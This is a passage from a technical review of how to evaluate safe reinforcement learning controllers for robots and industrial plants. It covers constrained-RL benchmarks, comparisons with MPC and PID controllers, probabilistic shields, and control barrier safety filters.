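where Δ is the change in the policy's parameters, g and b are the predicted effects of that change on return and cost, and D measures the distance between the two policies. Suppose the cost is 30 and the largest permitted step can reduce it by 2. CPO spends two updates on cost alone. At the third, the limit is within reach, and CPO can use part of the step to improve reward. FOCOPS solves a similar problem with simpler calculations and uses a multiplier to weigh cost within each step.

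CRPO updates the policy to increase reward when the estimated cost is within the limit, and to reduce cost when it exceeds the limit. PPO-Sauté adds the remaining cost budget to the state, so the agent can act differently when little of the budget is left.

### The CRAX comparison

CRAX runs both the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. At its peak it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium, and the full comparison took two weeks on one processor instead of nearly a year. Its eight tasks use simulated robots:

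- Point Goal: drive to targets past hazards.
- Point Push: push a block to a target past hazards.
- Point Circle: circle a point without leaving a boundary.
- Reacher Reach: touch a target with a two-link arm without crossing hazards.
- Humanoid Velocity: run without exceeding a speed limit.
- Humanoid Height: move forward under a low ceiling.
- Walker Pathway: walk without stepping on hazards.
- Spider Lift: walk with certain feet off the ground.

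Each task has three levels of difficulty, which makes 24 settings. In Reacher Reach, for example, the levels have 4, 7 and 10 hazards. None of the tasks is industrial, though Point Goal resembles steering a warehouse vehicle and Reacher Reach resembles controlling a robot arm.

Tomilin and colleagues tested the seven safe methods described above, other than CPO, along with ordinary PPO. They trained each for 500 million steps with ten seeds and evaluated the final policies over 128 episodes. A method is safe in a setting if its average cost is below 25, and the safe method with the highest reward wins that setting.

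| Method | Safe settings | Wins | Highest average cost in any setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 96% (23 of 24) | 2 | 25.3 |
| FOCOPS | 83% (20) | 6 | 32.5 |
| PPO-PID | 79% (19) | 1 | 26.5 |
| P3O | 71% (17) | 8 | 29.0 |
| CRPO | 58% (14) | 3 | 36.3 |
| PPO-Cost | 50% (12) | 1 | 418.0 |
| PPO-Sauté | 25% (6) | 1 | 480.5 |
| PPO, no constraint | 12% (3) | 2 | 1,244.7 |

The main trade-off is between PPO-Lag, which was safe in 96% of settings but won only two, and P3O, which was safe in 71% and won eight. PPO-Lag often gave up a lot of reward. At the hardest level of Point Goal, it earned 7.0, while P3O earned 56.0 and was also safe, with a cost of 23.5.

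The percentages don show how badly a policy failed. In the seven settings where P3O was unsafe, its average cost was between 25.2 and 29.0, while one of PPO-Sauté's failures had a cost of 480.5. An operator who could tolerate a cost of 29 would therefore find P3O acceptable in every setting. Almost every policy in the table would be unacceptable to an operator who could not tolerate a cost of 25.

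Constrained methods tend to end up close to the cost limit, so small differences in cost also decide many of the results. At the easiest level of Point Goal, FOCOPS earned a reward of 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was too high to count as safe, so PPO-Lag won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. If costs up to 25.5 counted as safe, CRPO would be safe in 18 settings instead of 14 and have five wins instead of three, while PPO-Lag would drop to one win.

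Some of the safe results come from robots that barely moved. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, FOCOPS earned a reward of 877, compared with 9,137 for P3O. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O ranked first with a reward of only 0.1, while unconstrained PPO earned 15.6. In three settings, including the easiest level of Walker Pathway, even unconstrained PPO met the safety limit. These three settings raise every cautious method's safety percentage but provide little evidence of how well it handles constraints.

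Each CRAX average covers ten policies, one per seed, but an operator would install only one. If the ten policies have an average cost of 24.9, about half of them could exceed the limit.

When Tomilin and colleagues trained four of the methods from camera images, rewards fell and the limit became harder to meet. On five of the eight tasks, no method learned anything useful, including unconstrained PPO. The results in the table therefore should not be extended to a robot that depends on a camera.

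### Violations during training

Tomilin and colleagues also measured how far PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, P3O and FOCOPS exceeded the limit during training, which the final policies do not show. They reported the average excess as a fraction of the limit on the eight easiest settings. P3O, the method with the most wins, had the highest excess on every task except Point Circle, as one would expect from its slowly growing penalty. It also had the highest reward efficiency, a measure of how early in training a method reaches a good reward.

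On Humanoid Velocity, P3O exceeded the cost limit of 25 per episode by an average of more than 25 units. At 2,000 steps per episode, its 500 million steps make up about 250,000 episodes, so the total excess was over 6 million units. Its final policy passed, with an average cost of 19.3.

PPO-PID exceeded the limit less than PPO-Lag on every task where either did. PPO-PID was designed to do this, since a multiplier that reacts quickly should overshoot less. FOCOPS was the only one of the four methods to stay within the limit throughout training on Humanoid Velocity, but it hardly learned to run.

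Tomilin and colleagues trained agents first without a constraint and then with one, using half of the steps for each stage. They tested this on the hardest level of four tasks. It helped on Walker Pathway. On Reacher Reach, every method except FOCOPS was still over the limit at the end, so unsafe behavior learned in the first stage can persist through a long period of constrained training.

### How many seeds a ranking needs

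Two training runs with identical settings can produce very different policies. To measure this variation, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method with 20 seeds on the easiest level of each task. They calculated the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around the average final score, as a percentage of that average.

| Seeds | Half-width of the interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% |
| 3 | 40% |
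| 5 | 22% |

With three seeds, if the average reward is 100, the true average could be anywhere from 60 to 140. Adding seeds beyond five narrows this interval slowly. At ten seeds, the interval was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but still about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway.

An interval of ±30% is wide enough to put some of the CRAX wins in doubt. On the easiest level of Point Push, FOCOPS earned 64.3 and P3O earned 47.7. If both averages have intervals of ±30%, the interval for the difference of 16.6 is about −7 to 41, so P3O could be the better method.

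A narrow interval can also be misleading. On Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to give similar results. The error from using so few seeds may be large. On Reacher Reach, P3O earned 98.6 in the main comparison with ten seeds, but 31.4 in a three-seed test with the same listed settings and number of steps. PPO-Sauté won the main comparison there with 176.6, but earned 24.8 in its three-seed test. Either a few runs differed enormously or the configurations were not quite identical, and in both cases PPO-Sauté's win is unreliable.

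More evaluation episodes cannot replace more training seeds. Running one policy for 10,000 episodes measures that policy precisely but doesn't show how a policy trained with a different seed would perform.

### How tuning can reverse a ranking

The main CRAX comparison uses default settings that other researchers had tuned for unconstrained running tasks. One of them is PPO's clip, which limits how much the probability of an action can change in an update. A clip of 0.3 allows a change of about 30%, and a clip of 0.1 allows about 10%. Most of the safe methods in CRAX build on PPO and use the clip, but FOCOPS does not. Tomilin and colleagues varied this and other settings on the easiest level of three tasks, with 300 million steps and three seeds. These are the rewards:

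| Task | FOCOPS, default | PPO-Lag, clip 0.3 (default) | PPO-Lag, clip 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 36.8 | 33.9 | 37.2 |
| Point Push | 50.3 | 25.3 | 81.2 |
| Reacher Reach | 112.9 | 38.0 | 108.7 |

With the default clip, FOCOPS earns twice as much reward as PPO-Lag on Point Push and three times as much on Reacher Reach. With a clip of 0.1, PPO-Lag earns far more than FOCOPS on Point Push and about the same on the other two tasks, and its cost is below 25 on all three. Three seeds are too few to trust small differences, but the rewards of PPO-PID and P3O on Point Push also jump with the 0.1 clip, both to about 82.

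Tuning also improves FOCOPS. Loosening its limit on policy changes raised its reward on Point Push to 71.2 in a longer run, though it remained behind the others. An evaluator therefore has to tune both methods in a comparison. The reported win for FOCOPS on Point Push may come entirely from a default setting that suited it better.

The clip is not a safety setting, so an evaluator who tuned only the safety settings would have missed this. PPO-Lag's reward on Point Push stayed between 24 and 39 when its multiplier learning rate changed from 3 to 10 or 30. Costs stayed near the limit for most settings of PPO-Lag, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, but not for PPO-Sauté. One value of PPO-Sauté's budget discount produced costs between 84 and 102, and another produced safe policies that earned almost no reward on the two navigation tasks. Its score of 25% in the main comparison therefore reflects the choice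 of setting as much as the method.

### Learned controllers against recipes and nonlinear MPC

CRAX includes no conventional controller, so an operator cannot use its results to decide whether to replace one. Brandner and Lucia tested their method, which learns the numbers in an operation recipe, against the alternatives a chemical plant would consider. Their simulated reactor makes a polymer in batches from water and monomer. The controller sets the feed rate and the temperatures of the water entering two cooling devices. It must respect hard constraints, including one on the temperature the contents would reach without cooling. A batch ends when 99% of the monomer has reacted.

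The recipe has three phases and 14 numbers, such as how fast to increase the feed, the target temperature and the gains of the main temperature controller. The agent chooses each number when the recipe calls for it, based on the current state of the reactor. Brandner and Lucia trained agents with three different rewards (more product, shorter batches, or both) and tried 96 combinations of settings for each. They ran four kinds of controller from 50 starting conditions that the agents had not trained on:

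| Controller | Average batch time | Constraint violations |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear MPC with an exact model | Shortest | Almost none |
| Recipe with learned numbers | Over an hour shorter than the fixed recipe | None |
| Recipe with fixed numbers | Third | Almost none |
| Agent that controls the inputs directly | Longest | 6.3 per batch, in 1.54% of states |

"Almost none" means at most 0.14 violations per batch, or 0.03% of states.

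MPC was the fastest, followed by the learned recipe. The direct agent was slower and less safe than the hand-written recipe, even though it was the best of the 288 direct agents that Brandner and Lucia trained. Only 58 of those agents finished all 50 batches within the five-hour limit, and two of the 58 broke constraints in fewer than 5% of states. The same algorithms with the same choice of settings worked well once they could act only through the recipe, so the improvement probably came from the restriction itself.

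The MPC baseline, like the one in PC-Gym, used the exact equations of the simulated process, so its batch time is an estimate of the best achievable. The fixed recipe used "reasonable" settings that nobody had optimized, while each learned recipe was the best of 96 attempts. Part of the hour the learned recipes saved may therefore come from better settings rather than from adapting them to each batch. Testing a fixed recipe with optimized settings would separate the two effects, and if that recipe did nearly as well, it would be a simpler option to install.

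The recipe's structure also came partly from watching how an MPC ran the reactor. The method is mainly for plants that cannot run MPC, and their experts would need to find an equally good structure another way. Fifty batches without a failure are limited evidence of safety, since a controller that failed in one batch out of 20 would still have about an 8% chance of achieving this.

### Other comparisons with MPC

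MPC also performed best in a later study from the same laboratory. Gerold, Brandner and Lucia (2026), in *Enhancing Control in Chemical Processes using Reinforcement from Human Feedback*, simulated a reactor in which microorganisms make penicillin. They trained a neural network to imitate an MPC but run much faster, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. Over 100 starting conditions, the MPC had an average return of 116.2 with no violations. The imitation had a return of 96.4 with three violations, and the best learned controller had 110.1 with none. Reinforcement learning thus closed about 69% of the gap in return between the imitation and the MPC.

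The best learned controller used a hybrid reward that combined a formula with an expert's preferences between pairs of runs, but it was the best of 25 training runs. Averaged over the top three training runs for each reward, the hybrid ranks last at 105.1, behind preferences alone at 105.6 and the formula alone at 106.3.

Earlier studies were more favourable to learning. *Benchmark study of reinforcement learning in controlling and optimizing batch processes* (Zhu, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) found that learned controllers performed about as well as MPC on a bioreactor and an industrial polyol process, and needed less computation while running. In *Reinforcement Learning for Batch Bioprocess Optimization* (2019), a learned policy beat nonlinear MPC on three simulated bioreactors even before it had adapted to the true process. The paper attributes this to MPC choosing its future inputs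 as though it would receive no further measurements, whereas a learned policy accounts for its ability to react to later measurements.

*Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization* (2020) reports the largest safety advantage. It tested controllers on a simulated reactor with random variation, a maximum temperature of 420 K and a maximum volume of 800 litres. Nonlinear MPC had a 66% probability of violating a constraint, compared with 9% for a constrained form of Q-learning. The MPC planned for average behaviour, so when the best plan ran along the temperature limit, random variation often pushed the reactor over it. The Q-learning method used "backoffs", safety margins that tighten the constraints during training. An engineer can also add a margin to an MPC, or use a version that plans for random disturbances, so this experiment mostly measures the value of a margin.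 A 9% probability of failure per batch would still be unacceptable for a dangerous reactor.

The quality of the MPC's model may explain much of the disagreement. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), which proposes a test for whether a control problem needs reinforcement learning, cites a 2021 finding that learning outperforms MPC when the model has large errors and performs about the same when the errors are small. In the two studies where MPC won, it could model the simulated process well. An evaluator should therefore run the MPC with the model it would have in the real plant, including the errors, and again with a perfect model to show how much improvement is possible.

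### Against a tuned PID controller

Gu, working at a company that sells AI for manufacturing, compared learned controllers with a PI controller (a PID controller without the derivative term) on the Industrial Benchmark, with a velocity target of 70. The returns are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Controller | Return |
|---|---|
| PI, best of 100 pairs of gains | −291.56 |
| Best agent trained with TD3, a standard algorithm | −204.92 |
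| PI with the agent's gain and shift settings, tuned again | −203.46 |

The agent beat the first PI controller by a wide margin, but that controller adjusted only velocity, with the benchmark's gain and shift settings fixed at neutral, while the agent could adjust all three. Once the PI controller used the agent's values for gain and shift, it did slightly better than the agent. The agent's advantage came from those two constant values, and the rest of the task did not need a learned policy.

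Of the two constants, gain was at the minimum of its range and shift at the maximum. An engineer who tried the four combinations of minimum and maximum values would have found this one without reinforcement learning. Adding this test to the baseline would be sensible before crediting the agent with finding these values.

The PI controller was also more reliable. Gu trained 50 agents with each algorithm, and those trained with TD3 either solved the task or failed badly. One failed agent drove velocity to 100 and kept it there. The study measures return and has no safety constraint, so it does not show which controller would be safer. However, an operator would have to identify the failed agents before choosing one to install.

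Similarly, in SafeOR-Gym's inventory task, a simple reorder rule earned more than any of the eight safe learning algorithms. In these studies, learning was most useful when it supplied settings to a conventional controller or when the available model was poor. The evidence for replacing a well-tuned controller outright is much weaker.

### What a fair comparison reports

Of the conditions for a fair comparison, equal tuning effort is the one that studies most often leave unclear. The evaluator should report how many configurations they tried for each controller and its results with the default and best settings. The conventional controller needs the same tuning and reporting, because a PID loop with untuned gains or an MPC with no safety margin is a weak baseline. After choosing the best configuration, the evaluator should retrain it with new seeds and test it on new starting conditions,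 because the best of many noisy scores usually overstates the controller's true performance.

Equal data is harder to define. Gu's 50 TD3 agents used 1.75 million steps in total, while tuning the PI controller used 20,000 if each pair of gains took one 200-step episode. An MPC may also need plant data to build its model, and that data should be counted. Learning algorithms given the same number of steps can still use different amounts of computation. In one CRAX test, PPO and an algorithm that reuses old data both had 500 million steps, but the second used each step about 16 times and took three times as long.

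The controllers should also have the same measurements and the same inputs to adjust, or the evaluator should test how much the difference matters. *Rich State Observations Empower Reinforcement Learning to Surpass PID* (2025), a study of a drone that balances a ball, gave its agent only the three error signals that the PID controller received. This tested whether the agent's advantage came from the learning method or from the extra measurements it normally has. If the extra measurements explain the advantage, adding a sensor to the existing control system may be the cheaper improvement.

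The count of training violations should include the tuning runs. Brandner and Lucia's 288 direct agents were harmless in a simulator, but finding the best one on a real reactor would have meant running all of them, including the 230 that could not finish every batch. The evaluator should also list the final cost of every seed, so that a reader can see how many policies exceeded the limit and by how much.

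The existing controller should face the same disturbances as the learned one. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) applies pushes of the same strengths and directions to a drone under a learned controller and under a model predictive controller, and records how hard the drone lands and how far from its goal. In a plant simulator, the evaluator can save each sequence of feed changes, sensor errors and equipment faults and replay it for every controller.

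Replaying the same sequences also makes the comparison more precise. In the penicillin study, the MPC's average return was 6.1 higher than the best learned controller's, but returns varied so much between starting conditions that comparing the two averages gives a confidence interval of about 0 to 12 for the difference. Subtracting one controller's return from the other's for each starting condition removes the variation they share. Pairing the runs also shows which disturbances cause safety failures in both controllers and which do so only in the learned one, so an engineer can examine the learned controller's additional failures case by case.

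## Testing methods that block or correct unsafe actions

Unlike Lagrangian and trust-region methods, a safety filter can keep correcting actions after training ends, so the evaluator has to test both the policy and the filter. If a filtered policy has no violations, the policy may be safe by itself, the filter may be correcting it constantly, or the test may never have challenged either.

### How a probabilistic shield works

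A shield removes the most dangerous actions from the agent's choices. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, first posted in 2018, build one for an agent that shares a space with other moving agents:

1. They record how the other agents move in small layouts and turn the counts into probabilities.
2. They build a model of every agent's position in the layout of interest. The model leaves out rewards, which have no effect on who collides with whom.
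3. For each action in each state, a model checker (a program that computes probabilities from such a model) finds the chance p of reaching a bad state within a fixed number of steps. It assumes that the agent makes the safest possible choices after this action.
4. The shield compares each action with the safest one available and allows action a only if

δ · p(a) ≤ p_min

where p_min is the risk of the safest action and δ lies between 0 and 1. A higher δ makes the shield stricter.

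Suppose a forklift at a crossing has a 1% chance of colliding if it waits, 1.5% if it turns and 5% if it drives straight on. With δ at 0.5, the shield allows any action with a risk of up to 2%, so it blocks only driving straight on.

The rule is relative, so its strictness varies between states. The shield allows an action with a 60% risk if the safest action has a 30% risk, but blocks an action with a one-in-a-million risk if the safest action has no risk at all.

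### Pac-Man and a warehouse floor

Jansen and colleagues tested the shield in Pac-Man, where the bad state is being caught by a ghost, and in a simulated warehouse, where it is a collision between forklifts. The safety specification concerned the chance of reaching a bad state within the next ten steps.

A full model of the classic Pac-Man maze, including which dots remain, has about 10⁵⁰ states. Leaving out the dots reduces this to about 10¹², which is still too many to check at once. The calculation was therefore divided into many models of about a million states, with each ghost handled separately. For the largest maze, it took about six hours on a single processor core.

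The agent was a simple Q-learner that trained for 300 episodes. It gained 10 points per dot and 500 for clearing the maze, and lost 1 point per step and 500 for being caught. These are averages over training:

| Maze | Ghosts | Score, no shield | Score, shield | Wins, no shield | Wins, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360 | 535 | 4% | 84% |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196 | 254 | 4% | 40% |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221 | −41 | 1% | 7% |
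| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129 | 340 | 0% | 0% |

Every episode ends in a win or a capture, so the failure rate is 100% minus the win rate. In the smallest maze, the shield cut the failure rate from 96% to 16%. In the largest, the ghosts still caught Pac-Man in essentially every game, but the score rose by 469 points because the shield delayed the capture and left time to collect more dots. Jansen and colleagues explain that looking ten steps ahead is not enough to avoid being surrounded by three or four ghosts.

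In the warehouse, a forklift collected packages and took them to an exit through corridors that were sometimes too narrow for two vehicles. The shield operated only at the crossings nearest the exit, where traffic was heaviest. Without it, the forklift delivered everything in 16% of episodes. This rose to 31% with two shielded crossings and 71% with eight, and the average score rose from −186 to 420. Shielding more crossings added little. Since an episode ends only with full delivery or a collision, about 29% of episodes with eight shielded crossings ended in a collision.

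The comparison gives the shield an advantage because the shield had a model of how the other forklifts move. The unshielded agent observed only whether another forklift was one or three steps away. A planner using the same model would have been a stronger baseline.

### Small risks that add up

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows that the δ rule does not limit the total risk of an episode. Its example has three stages. At each of the first two, the agent can choose a safe action or one with a 10% chance of immediate failure. The third stage has an unavoidable 10% risk.

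The safest policy therefore fails 10% of the time. Taking the risky action at the first stage raises this to 19%, which a shield with δ at 0.5 allows because half of 19% is less than 10%. The shield also allows the risky action at the second stage, where the failure rates to compare are again 19% and 10%. A policy that takes both risky actions fails 27.1% of the time. If the operator's limit were 20%, one risky action would be acceptable but two would not, so a shield that allows one and blocks a second has to keep a record of the agent's earlier actions.

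Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can guarantee such a limit in every problem without ever interfering with a policy that meets it. Suppose the agent is equally likely to reach either of two junctions, each with a safe and a fatal action, and the limit is a 50% chance of failure. A policy that takes the fatal action at only one junction meets the limit. But the shield acts only on the junction the agent has reached. If it allows the fatal action at both junctions, a policy that takes it at both will always fail. If it blocks the fatal action at either junction, it interferes with a policy that takes it only there and so meets the limit.

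Some proposed shields depend on the agent's history and permit a new choice only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. For any simpler shield, the evaluator should measure failures over whole episodes, even if every action passed its own check.

### How a control barrier filter works

Shields suit a short list of actions. For continuous commands, such as a speed or a valve position, engineers often use a control barrier function h. It is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside. Narava, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *CAPSULE*, state the condition that each action must meet, which with η as the rate is

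h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) · h(xₜ), with 0 < η ≤ 1

In one step, h may lose at most a fraction η of its value, so if it starts at or above zero it never becomes negative. The filter finds the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies this inequality:

minimize (u − u_policy)² subject to h(xₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − η) · h(xₜ)

Suppose a warehouse taxi drives towards a rack at a commanded speed u, and the controller acts every 0.1 seconds. Let h be the gap in metres. After one step the gap is h − 0.1u, so with η at 0.2 the condition becomes u ≤ 2h. If the policy always commands 2 metres per second, the filter does the following:

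| Gap | Highest speed allowed | Speed after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 6 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 1 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 0.1 m | 0.2 m/s | 0.2 m/s |

From half a metre on, the gap shrinks by 20% per step and never reaches zero.

This works only if the taxi can change speed at once. If it can slow down by at most 1 metre per second each second, it needs 2 metres to stop. But the filter first acts 1 metre from the rack, so the taxi hits the rack at about 1.4 metres per second. A better h would subtract the stopping distance from the gap.

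Finding a valid h gets much harder as the number of state variables grows. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, 2026) avoids the search by using a backup policy, such as full braking. The filter simulates the backup policy from the current state and keeps the system in states from which the backup can still reach a known safe region in time. In those states, the backup's action always satisfies the constraints. This guarantee assumes the equations of motion are known.

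### Why calibrated margins failed

When the equations are unknown, the filter has to use a learned model, and its predictions of h will be slightly wrong. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, studied this problem. A Koopman model replaces the state with a longer list of features z, whose next values are roughly linear in the current features and the action:

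zₜ₊₁ ≈ Azₜ + Buₜ

This lets the filter solve its optimization problem in under 0.2 milliseconds. To allow for model error, the filter requires the predicted h to exceed its lower bound by a margin ρ. Researchers usually collect data with one policy, hold some back, and set ρ to cover 95% of the errors on the held-back data.

The margins covered 94% to 96% of errors, as intended, on new episodes from the policy that collected the data. On the policies trained with reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3% for simulated quadrotors (drones with four rotors), with a median of 31% on one task.

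Kushwaha and Biron traced the failure to the data. The data-collecting policy was a trained controller with a little random noise added, so the state explained about 97% of the variation in its actions. As a result, the regression could not separate the motors' effects from the state's, and its estimate of one motor's effect on vertical speed had the wrong sign. The model was accurate only for actions like those of the original controller.

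Recalculating the margins on the new policy's data restored coverage but made them 5 to 13 times larger, and the motors could no longer satisfy some of the constraints. Adding much more noise during data collection worked better. Median coverage was between 88% and 96% on the quadrotor tasks, but only 64% and 53% for two simulated running robots.

Even years of records from an industrial plant may show very little about what a different controller's actions would do, because the existing controller chose nearly every input in response to the state. To remedy this, the operator would have to vary the inputs deliberately, within limits already known to be safe.

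### What the closed-loop certificate adds

Instead of relying on the margin, Kushwaha and Biron test the policy and filter together:

1. Before the test, they fix an acceptable share of unsafe episodes (5%), an acceptable chance of issuing a wrong certificate (5%) and a list of margins, from largest to smallest.
2. They run 300 new episodes with the largest margin. It passes if at most eight are unsafe.
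3. They repeat this with each smaller margin, always on new episodes, until one fails.
4. They use the last margin that passed.

The result bounds the probability of an unsafe episode without assuming anything about the model's accuracy. Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 received a certificate, and none of these was unsafe in more than 5% of a further 200 episodes. The procedure also works on policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed without one and 114 passed after the filter was added.

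Some policies became safe by doing much less of the task. On Walker, a two-legged running task with a speed limit, the certified policies had an average return of 318, compared with 2,546 at the original margin.

The order of the margins can also affect the outcome. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, the largest margin made the constraints impossible to satisfy together, so every policy failed at the first test. All 20 policies were certified with a second list of margins, chosen after this failure. Kushwaha and Biron report that allowing a second attempt raises the bound on the chance of a wrong certificate from 5% to 10%.

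The certificate applies to one fixed policy under the tested conditions and does not cover training. An unsafe share of up to 5% would be far too high if the unsafe outcome were a runaway reaction.

### Episodes that began outside the limits

The study also found a fault in Safe-Control-Gym, the simulator suggested earlier for testing disturbances. For the quadrotor tasks, it replaced the user's starting ranges with its own defaults without warning. As a result, about a third of episodes with the two-dimensional quadrotor and two thirds with the three-dimensional one began outside the angle limit. The default figure-eight path for the three-dimensional quadrotor also exceeded the speed limit on 41% of its steps, so a controller that followed it perfectly would have broken the constraint.

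An earlier version of the same study reported a 96.8% reduction in violations on quadrotor tracking under these conditions. Kushwaha and Biron withdrew the claim, corrected the setup and repeated every experiment.

An evaluator would have caught both problems by counting violations at step zero, before any controller had acted, and comparing the reference path with every limit. Published violation rates on these quadrotor tasks need the same checks before anyone relies on them.

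### A shielded microgrid

*Shielded Controller Units for RL with Operational Constraints Applied to Remote Microgrids* (Nekoei, Blondin-Massé and colleagues, 2026) applies shields to a problem with many industrial constraints. The simulated microgrid supplies a village with a wind turbine, a battery and two fuel generators. Supply must match demand every minute. A generator needs three minutes to warm up and five to cool down, must run for at least 30 minutes, and may average at most 70% of its rated power over 48 hours. The battery should stay between 10% and 90% full, with a small emergency reserve below that.

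Each minute, the agent decides whether to start or stop a generator and how much to charge or discharge the battery. A hierarchy of controllers then enforces the limits. Each device has a controller that corrects commands outside that device's limits. Another controller coordinates the generators, and the top one balances supply and demand. Each controller uses a digital twin to predict how the equipment below it will respond.

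The hardest case is a shortage that begins while a generator is warming up or cooling down, when it can be unavailable for up to eight minutes. Before accepting a start or stop command, the top unit simulates the next nine minutes under two scenarios. In the worst-case scenario, demand rises and wind falls at their fastest historical rates while the battery discharges at full power. In the other, demand and wind stay constant, but emergency reserves cannot be used. If a shortage occurs in either simulation, the unit replaces the command with the closest one that avoids it.

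The learned controller used 24% less fuel than a current industry rule-based policy, with similar battery wear. The results are averages of ten training runs over 100 simulated days, and there were no constraint violations. The other baselines were a random policy and three simple greedy policies, all with the shields on. Nekoei and colleagues also trained an agent with Lagrange multipliers and without the nine-minute check. It avoided shortages but used more fuel than the shielded agent.

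The industry rule always keeps one generator running, which burns at least 40 litres of fuel an hour, even at minimum load. Average demand exceeds average available wind power by only 48 kW, so much of the saving may come from switching both generators off. A rule that could also do this would be a useful extra baseline, as would MPC.

The simulation uses one year of real demand and wind data from remote microgrids, along with realistic forecasts. Training episodes began at random times in that year, and the test used the first ten days of each month from February to November. Nekoei and colleagues do not say they kept the test days out of training, so the result for a new year may be somewhat worse than the 24%.

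The absence of violations is also weaker evidence of safety because the digital twins had exact data on every device's state. If the historical extremes came from the same year as the test, demand and wind could also never change faster than the shield was built to handle. The test therefore mainly confirms that the shield's logic is correct. A harder test would use another year's data, add sensor errors and include a generator that fails to start, since the nine-minute check depends on being able to start one.

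### How often the filter acts

An evaluator should report the share of steps on which the filter changed the action, and by how much. In the Koopman study, this share was close to zero for a quadrotor following a path. On two running tasks, it was about 26% (Walker) and about 86% (HalfCheetah). A low share can mean that the policy is careful or that the filter covers very little.

A high share does not guarantee safety either. On Walker, the agent broke the speed limit at least once in 79.7% of episodes with the filter at its original margin, and in 80.0% with the filter off.

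Corrections can also make the task harder. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a barrier filter often pushed a robot into states its policy had not learned to handle, and the robot failed more often. A filter that only slowed the robot along its planned path had a 37% higher success rate. Evaluations therefore need to measure task success with the filter on and off.

Penalizing the agent for each correction is meant to reduce corrections, and it has had mixed results. On CartPole, 4 of 10 agents trained without a penalty never learned the task, because the filter turned many different commands into the same action and the agent could not tell which commands were better. With a small penalty, all four learned it. In the microgrid, a penalty made the agent too cautious, and it kept the generators on for longer. The only reliable way to find out whether a penalty helps is to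 train with and without it.

### Whether a safe action always exists

Sometimes every available action breaks a constraint. Many barrier filters then use slack, which allows a violation but keeps it as small as possible. Shields have similar fallbacks. The one in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows actions close to the safest available when none is safe enough. These fallbacks keep the program running, but the safety guarantee doesn't hold while they are active, so the evaluator should log each time one is used.

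In Point Run 0, one of the Koopman study's navigation tasks, a robot runs along a corridor and has to turn before it can push away from a wall, but the filter checks only one step ahead. The filter used slack, meaning it relaxed the safety constraint, on 10.6% of steps. With the filter, 26% of episodes were unsafe, compared with 16% for a Lagrangian method without one. Larger safety margins only increased the slack.

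Before training, Kushwaha and Biron compared the margin with the largest change in h that the robot could make in one step. The ratio was 0.91 on this task and 1.38 on a similar one. They treat any ratio below 2 as a warning, so the check flagged both tasks, even though the filter had no unsafe episodes on the second. The check is therefore only a rough guide.

### Which constraints the filter covers

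A filter can enforce only the constraints written into it. When the quadrotor followed a path in three dimensions, the Koopman filter covered only the minimum altitude, although the simulator also had limits on speed, angle and rotation.

| Method | Episodes below minimum altitude | Steps that broke any limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safety method | 2.0% | 12.2% | 212 |
| SAC with filter | 0% | 12.6% | 213 |
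| SAC with Lagrange multiplier | 0% | 0.0% | 204 |
| SAC with both | 0% | 0.0% | 204 |

The filter enforced the altitude limit perfectly, but it was no better than ordinary SAC when all limits were counted. Combining it with a Lagrange multiplier also enforced the remaining limits, though only on average. A report should list every constraint in the plant, along with the component that enforces it and the rate at which the constraint is violated.

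### When the filter's model is wrong

The earlier shields need to know the probabilities that matter for safety. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead learns a set of plausible models and guards against the worst of them, so its guarantee holds for the true system with a stated level of confidence. CAPSULE's filter uses a larger safety margin where its learned model is less certain.

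A test should change the simulated plant without updating the filter to match. When Kushwaha and Biron made the three-dimensional quadrotor 5% heavier, the filtered policy fell below the minimum altitude in every episode. The result was almost the same when they gave the filter the simulator's own equations for the normal weight. The quadrotor's thrust could vary by only 10% around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of that range. The failures were therefore mainly due to limited thrust, which a better learned model would not have fixed.

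### With the filter switched off

A filter can stop working if a sensor fails or its calculation takes too long. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) warns that an agent may come to depend on its filter. In the Koopman study, this dependence varied greatly by task. Without the filter, the average share of unsafe episodes was at most 2.1% on the quadrotor tasks, between 15% and 30% on CartPole and at least 80% on the running tasks.

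*Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin, 2026) reports an even larger effect with three simulated robots crossing a space with four obstacles. SAC agents trained with a barrier filter collided in 98.3% of episodes when it was removed. All of them still reached their goals, so they would have scored perfectly on task success. During training, the filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe commands and kept near-collisions out of the data.

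Their solution is to create artificial near-collision states during training, compute the filter's action in each, and train the policy to imitate it. When run without the filter, the resulting policies had no collisions in the same test, although 93.4% of robots reached their goals instead of all. In a test with 16 robots instead of three, and two obstacles, 7% of episodes had a collision.

Removing the filter also reduces computation. A joint filter must check every pair of robots, so going from three robots to 20 raises the number of pairs from 3 to 190. Gadipudi and colleagues measured an increase in computation time from 0.3 to 16.9 milliseconds per step, and the higher figure is a third of the time available. For a warehouse with many taxis, the evaluator should therefore time the filter with the full fleet and record what happens when it finishes late.

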